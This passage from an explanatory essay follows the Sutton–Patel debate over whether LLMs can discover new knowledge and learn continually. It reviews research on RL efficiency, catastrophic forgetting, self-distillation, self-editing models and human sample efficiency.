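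*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to argue for a curriculum, which orders the training problems so that success on one prepares the model for the next. A model would learn most from the problems it never solves, but these give it no reward to learn from. On this evidence, reward can take a model beyond what it learned by imitation, but the usual training method does this poorly and causes the model to lose other abilities.

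### Mathematics, physics and old books

Developers have since built models far more capable than the small ones in these experiments. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. No text contained the disproof, so the model cannot have copied it.

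Sendhil Mullainathan, an MIT computer scientist who worked on the planetary experiment, called the result a real conceptual advance, 张 reported. He thought the model did more than search by brute force, because it introduced some small new abstractions. But he said it was still combining ideas from the existing mathematical literature, and he did not think it comparable to Einstein's leap. The result is strong evidence that a system that starts from human text can discover things people have not. It doesn't show how much reward contributed, because pretraining and the long search for an answer also played a part.

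Sutton can accept all this, because he had already told Patel that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning about the empirical world. The reason he gave Sequoia Capital is that proof-checking software such as Lean determines exactly how each step changes the state of the proof, just as the rules of a game determine what each move does. A system can therefore plan without first learning how its world works.

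Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction within science in *LLMs can't jump*. He thinks an LLM could plausibly have worked out general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions. But he argues that it could not have found those assumptions, because they could not be deduced from anything and there were too few observations to suggest them. The disproof of Erdős's conjecture doesn't refute this argument, since it began from axioms mathematicians already accept.

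Sutton's distinction helps explain why RL on language models succeeded first in mathematics and code. But DreamerV3 had to learn how Minecraft works, and it succeeded because attempts were as easy to make as they are in Go. How easy attempts are to make may matter as much as whether the rules are known in advance.

Researchers need to know what a model has already read to find out what it can discover for itself. Sutton complained to Patel that LLMs are "not a good way to do science" because nobody knows exactly what went into them. Several groups have tried to fix this by training models only on old text, which also lets them test Patel's thought experiment about 1900 in practice.

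张 reported that Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on text from before 1900. Hla then described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and the lift thought experiment that helped Einstein towards general relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It did not develop the idea, and it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics without grasping how the phenomena were related.

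Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, described a larger, 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. They proposed testing whether such models could arrive at later inventions, such as Alan Turing's 1936 account of a universal computing machine, but reported no such discovery. They also tested whether models with no knowledge of digital computers could write Python programs after seeing a few examples. The models managed only one-line programs and small changes to the examples. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

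These results fit Patel's guess that a model trained on data from 1900 would not find relativity, but they are weak evidence about LLMs in general. Some later text got into the training data, and talkie could name laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, so a success might not have been a real discovery. The failures are also hard to interpret because the models are so small. Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would still be far weaker than the systems now proving new theorems.

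## Learning on the job, the weakness Patel grants

Patel disputes much of Sutton's case, but he accepts that LLMs cannot learn on the job. An employee is usually more useful after six months at a company than on the first day, whereas an LLM's weights are the same after six months of use. Patel and Sutton disagree about how hard this is to fix and whether the fix can start from existing models.

Some AI products already have features that resemble continual learning. One is in-context learning, in which a model adapts to its current input while its weights stay fixed. A user can teach it an invented notation with one example, but it loses the notation when the conversation ends. Some assistants also save notes about a user and add them to later inputs. When Huang mentioned such memories in the Sequoia Capital conversation, Sutton answered, "Their weights never change."

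The code editor Cursor has an autocomplete model, Tab, whose weights do change. As Javed understands it, the company collects data from many users and makes one update from the whole batch. He considers this an inefficient kind of continual learning, because someone who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data. "We can do as much pre-training as we want," he said, as long as the model keeps learning afterwards. His position is much milder than Sutton's complaint that LLMs start in the wrong place.

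### Why preparation is not enough

Sutton wants continual learning because of the big world hypothesis, which Javed wrote up as a paper. It holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains many other agents. An agent therefore has to rely on rough approximations, and it does best with ones that suit the part of the world it is in. Nobody can know during training which part that will be. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) develops a formal version of the hypothesis in which the agent is a computation inside its environment.

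Patel reached a similar conclusion by thinking about jobs. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025), he describes a dinner with a biologist who had to decide whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher there said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel replies that human workers are valuable because nobody has to build a separate training pipeline for each small task they do, such as reading slides prepared in one laboratory's particular way.

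The hypothesis implies that an agent must adapt, but not that it must change its weights. If the input could hold everything particular to a job, in-context learning might be enough. Javed answers that some learning has to replace old knowledge as well as add to it. People who lose the sense of where their limbs are cannot walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk by watching their feet. They have to revise something that had been true all their lives and that their way of walking depended on. It is hard to see how adding notes to a network's input could produce that kind of revision.

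### One bit per episode

RLVR does change the weights, but Patel thinks it extracts too little from experience to serve as learning on the job. He wrote in October 2025 that a model learns about one bit per episode from a pass-or-fail reward, even if the episode is tens of thousands of tokens long. He gave the formula in a later post on the Dwarkesh Podcast website. If the model succeeds with probability p, the result carries on average at most

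H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.08 at p = 0.01 and 0.01 at p = 0.001, since a learner that nearly always fails finds out little by failing again. In pretraining the learner sees the right token and gains −log₂ p bits, which is 6.6 bits at p = 0.01 and more when p is lower.

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative), Toby Ord estimates that a model gains up to 16 bits per token early in pretraining and about 3 for most of it. At 3 bits per token, 30,000 tokens of text would provide 90,000 bits, while an RL episode of the same length provides at most one bit.

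Patel adds that a model trained from scratch would spend most of its training at low success rates. He assumes that each tenfold improvement takes about the same amount of computation, so getting from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much as getting from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10. Self-play avoids this problem because evenly matched players get close to a full bit of information from every game.

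These bits may still be worth more than the ones from pretraining. Patel concedes that they bear directly on the task, while pretraining mostly teaches what the internet looks like. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, develops this point in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). He observes that RL often improves an LLM greatly in as few as ten training steps, which would be hard to explain if only the number of bits mattered. He argues that nearly all the updates from next-token prediction concern something other than success at the task. But he agrees with Patel that pretraining has to bring the model to a workable success rate first.

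The limit also applies only to a learner that uses the final result alone. Patel's example is an entrepreneur on her second company, who learned very little from whether the first one succeeded and a great deal from what happened along the way. Sutton's agent would also learn this way, through its transition model. Patel writes that the nearest equivalent for an LLM would be to fine-tune it, or train it further, on every token it observes. Researchers have told him that the simplest way of doing this does not work very well.

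### Fine-tuning as a tool

To address this weakness, Patel suggests letting the model choose its own training material. LLMs can already call tools such as a search engine in the middle of a task, and fine-tuning could be another. An outer loop of RL would reward the model for teaching itself well enough to solve problems too large for its context. The reward would still carry only about one bit of information, but the model would use it to learn how to study, and would get most of its knowledge from studying. Patel is "genuinely agnostic" about how well this would work, but he is hopeful because in-context learning emerged by itself when developers trained models on long sequences.

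Four months earlier, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT had published something close to this in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They gave a 7-billion-parameter model a short passage and asked it to write down the passage's implications. They fine-tuned the model on these notes, then asked it questions about the passage without letting it see the text. They used its score as the reward, and over two rounds of RL the model learned to write notes that were better to train on.

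The untrained model answered 32.7% of the questions correctly without seeing the passage. Fine-tuning on the passage itself raised this only to 33.5%, and fine-tuning on the model's first attempts at notes raised it to 39.7%. After RL the score was 47.0%, slightly higher than with notes written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model. In a second experiment, a smaller model chose its own training settings for visual puzzles. It succeeded 72.5% of the time, compared with 20% before RL. However, the test had only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

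This is good evidence that a model can learn to teach itself. But the method, SEAL, needs questions with known answers for every passage, and few jobs supply those. Trying one set of notes also takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the system has to fine-tune and test a whole model.

Its most serious problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material erases what a network learned before. When Zweiger and colleagues trained SEAL on one passage after another, its scores on earlier passages gradually fell. In *Self-Consolidating Language Models*, Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a similar procedure for 100 passages, after which the model correctly answered 1.3% of questions about the earlier ones. They then trained a model to choose which of its layers to update, and rewarded it for retaining earlier passages as well as for learning new ones. This raised the score to 20.5%,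 still below the 28.2% that the same model scored without any updates.

### Adding knowledge without losing it

Other work suggests that forgetting depends heavily on how the model is trained. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a 4-billion-parameter model twenty invented facts in turn, such as that a metal named Zorvathine melts when it cools below −10 °C. The model later answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly when it was trained repeatedly on the same statement of each fact, and 46% when it was trained on 24 varied examples per fact.

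Retention depended on how the later facts were taught. In a separate test, the model still remembered a fact after ten further lessons about 46% of the time when those lessons were varied and about 8% of the time when they were repetitive, regardless of how it had learned the fact itself. The model also retained much of the knowledge it had stopped using. When the repetitively trained model failed every question about a fact, it typically kept 69% of the increase in likelihood that training had given the original statement. This is encouraging for anyone who thinks forgetting is curable, though 46% after only twenty facts is still poor.

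A more promising approach turns in-context learning into changes in the weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the same model acts as both teacher and student, but only the teacher sees a demonstration. The student writes its own answers and learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each token. Shenfeld and colleagues report that one model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at earlier ones. This is close to what Patel hoped for, because the flexibility models show in context becomes permanent.

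*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on an 8-billion-parameter model that had to learn tool use, then finance, then biology. Only a version of self-distillation finished at or above its starting level in all three. A method that rewrote the model's instructions gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of that gain while learning biology. But self-distillation struggled to replace outdated facts, and ordinary RL did better at that. *iSDFT* (2026) also cites evidence that self-distillation can increase forgetting. A worker needs to both keep old knowledge and revise it, and no method in the comparison was best at both.

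In November 2026, Fan, He and colleagues went further than Patel's proposal by removing fine-tuning altogether. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, they let a 27-billion-parameter model inspect its own weights and write new values into them directly. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points. The edit seems to have repaired a fault more than it added knowledge. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it ran out of space. Each session started from the original weights, so the improvements did not accumulate. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) describes a system in which the edited model makes the next edit.

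These results show that existing LLMs can learn a little after training, which is more than Sutton's criticism suggests. They don't yet support Patel's guess that fairly simple additions could replicate continual learning, because the models learned dozens of facts or a few skills, and a job involves learning both for years.

### Oak Lab's cure

At Oak Lab, their new laboratory, Sutton and Javed want to build agents that never stop learning. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the right algorithm. His main remedy is to give every weight its own step size, which controls how far it moves in response to an error:

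wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ,

where wᵢ is a weight, gᵢ the gradient of the error with respect to it and αᵢ its step size. In the simplest form of gradient descent, α is the same for all weights, so a new example can disturb the whole network. In Sutton's version the network learns the step sizes as well as the weights. If a weight that supports a lot of old knowledge has a step size of 0.000001 and a spare one has 0.01, the same gradient moves the spare weight 10,000 times as far. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, and new learning would happen in the few places that had room for it.

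The other remedy is continual backpropagation, which keeps supplying the network with new random units. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, a *Nature* paper Sutton co-authored, showed why this might be necessary. They trained image networks on thousands of small tasks in a row, such as telling cats from houses. The networks reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks, but by the 2,000th they did about as well as a simple linear network, or worse. Resetting a tiny share of little-used units at each step prevented the decline.

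That is strong evidence about a different problem. Dohare and colleagues studied networks that lose the ability to learn new things, which they distinguish from forgetting old ones. In one experiment they kept training on the old images so that forgetting would not interfere. They also did not test any language models. Protection against forgetting would have to come mainly from the learned step sizes, and Sutton's claim of a cure is a forecast, because he said he hopes to combine the two remedies "in the next couple years".

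Javed doesn't think anyone can use these algorithms to update an existing model, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. Somebody would have to train a new foundation model from scratch. If he is right, Patel's plan to add continual learning to today's LLMs will fail, and AI companies will have to discard weights they spent a fortune training.

If existing models had to be replaced, the comparison with fossil fuel would still hold in a weaker form, because a new model could learn from the same human text. Javed gave no experimental evidence that existing models are unsuitable. The self-distillation results suggest that they can safely learn at least a few new skills, though it is unknown whether they can learn thousands.

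### How much less data people need

Patel has come to see continual learning as a harder problem since his reply to Sutton. In October 2025 he thought some fairly straightforward technique might solve it. By December he was writing that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, though he expected companies to release partial versions sooner. He also presented believers in rapid progress with a dilemma about companies paying to train models in advance on skills such as using Excel. He argued that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, human-like AI is not imminent.

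One answer is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as web browsers, but says most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Another answer is that automated AI researchers will find the missing algorithm. In December, Patel called it "super implausible" that systems without a child's ability to learn could do this. His 2026 defence of superintelligence by 2030 is in tension with that remark.

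In June 2026, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel turned to sample efficiency, or how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million tokens of language by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The first figure is reasonable, because 2,000 words an hour for 16 hours a day over 18 years comes to 210 million words. But he describes the difference as close to a million-fold, which is true only at the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times what a person gets, and 200 trillion is a million times.

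Larger models need less data, so part of the difference might come from the brain's size. By Patel's figures it has 100 trillion synapses, while a frontier model has roughly 5 trillion parameters. He uses a scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to argue that size cannot be the main explanation. The law predicts a model's loss L from its number of parameters N and training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

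where E, A and B are constants. If developers divide their computation between size and data in the best way, the size term A/N^0.34 equals 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, times the data term. A model with infinitely many parameters would have no size term, so its data term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the loss. It would then need less data by a factor of

(1 + 0.28/0.34)^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5.

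A model that used ten trillion tokens would still need about 1.2 trillion, nearly 6,000 times as many as a person. Patel concludes that people are "on a different scaling curve altogether". The calculation is sound for models of this kind, but it assumes the formula holds far beyond the sizes anyone has tested. It also compares the data needed to predict text equally well, but people don't use their data for that. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even small language models predict the next token better than people do.

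People usually reply that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons. A teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours has already spent 16 years learning how objects move, whereas a network may start with random weights. In a 2018 experiment, Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could not recognise ladders or enemies. The time people needed to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20.

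Better algorithms can also make learning more efficient. EfficientZero V2, a 2024 system that learns a model of each game and plans with it, beat the human benchmark on average across a set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. This weakens Patel's claim that machines learn far less efficiently than humans, though the system uses the kind of learned model Sutton recommends. It did badly at some games that required long exploration.

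People also take in far more than words. Patel allows that sight and the other senses might bring a person's total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. That would shrink the gap with models trained on ten to a hundred trillion tokens to a factor of a hundred to several thousand. He answers that people who are blind or deaf miss much of this input and are just as intelligent. This is good reason to doubt that the quantity of sensory data explains human learning, though it doesn't show that people could do without such experience altogether.

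Patel has a stronger argument about what happens after pretraining. By then an LLM has read more than any person could, so it no longer lacks a prior. Yet developers hire hundreds of experts to teach it each new skill, while a programmer who knows several languages can learn another without so many teachers. Patel accepts that this inefficiency may not matter commercially when a task is common, because a company can pay for the training once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. It matters much more for the unusual tasks that make up the rest of a job.

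Even so, the same LLM can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once, provided the documentation stays in its input. This in-context learning is faster than learning through changes to its weights. Patel's hope of building on existing models therefore depends more on finding a reliable way to make what they learn in context permanent than on giving them more human text.
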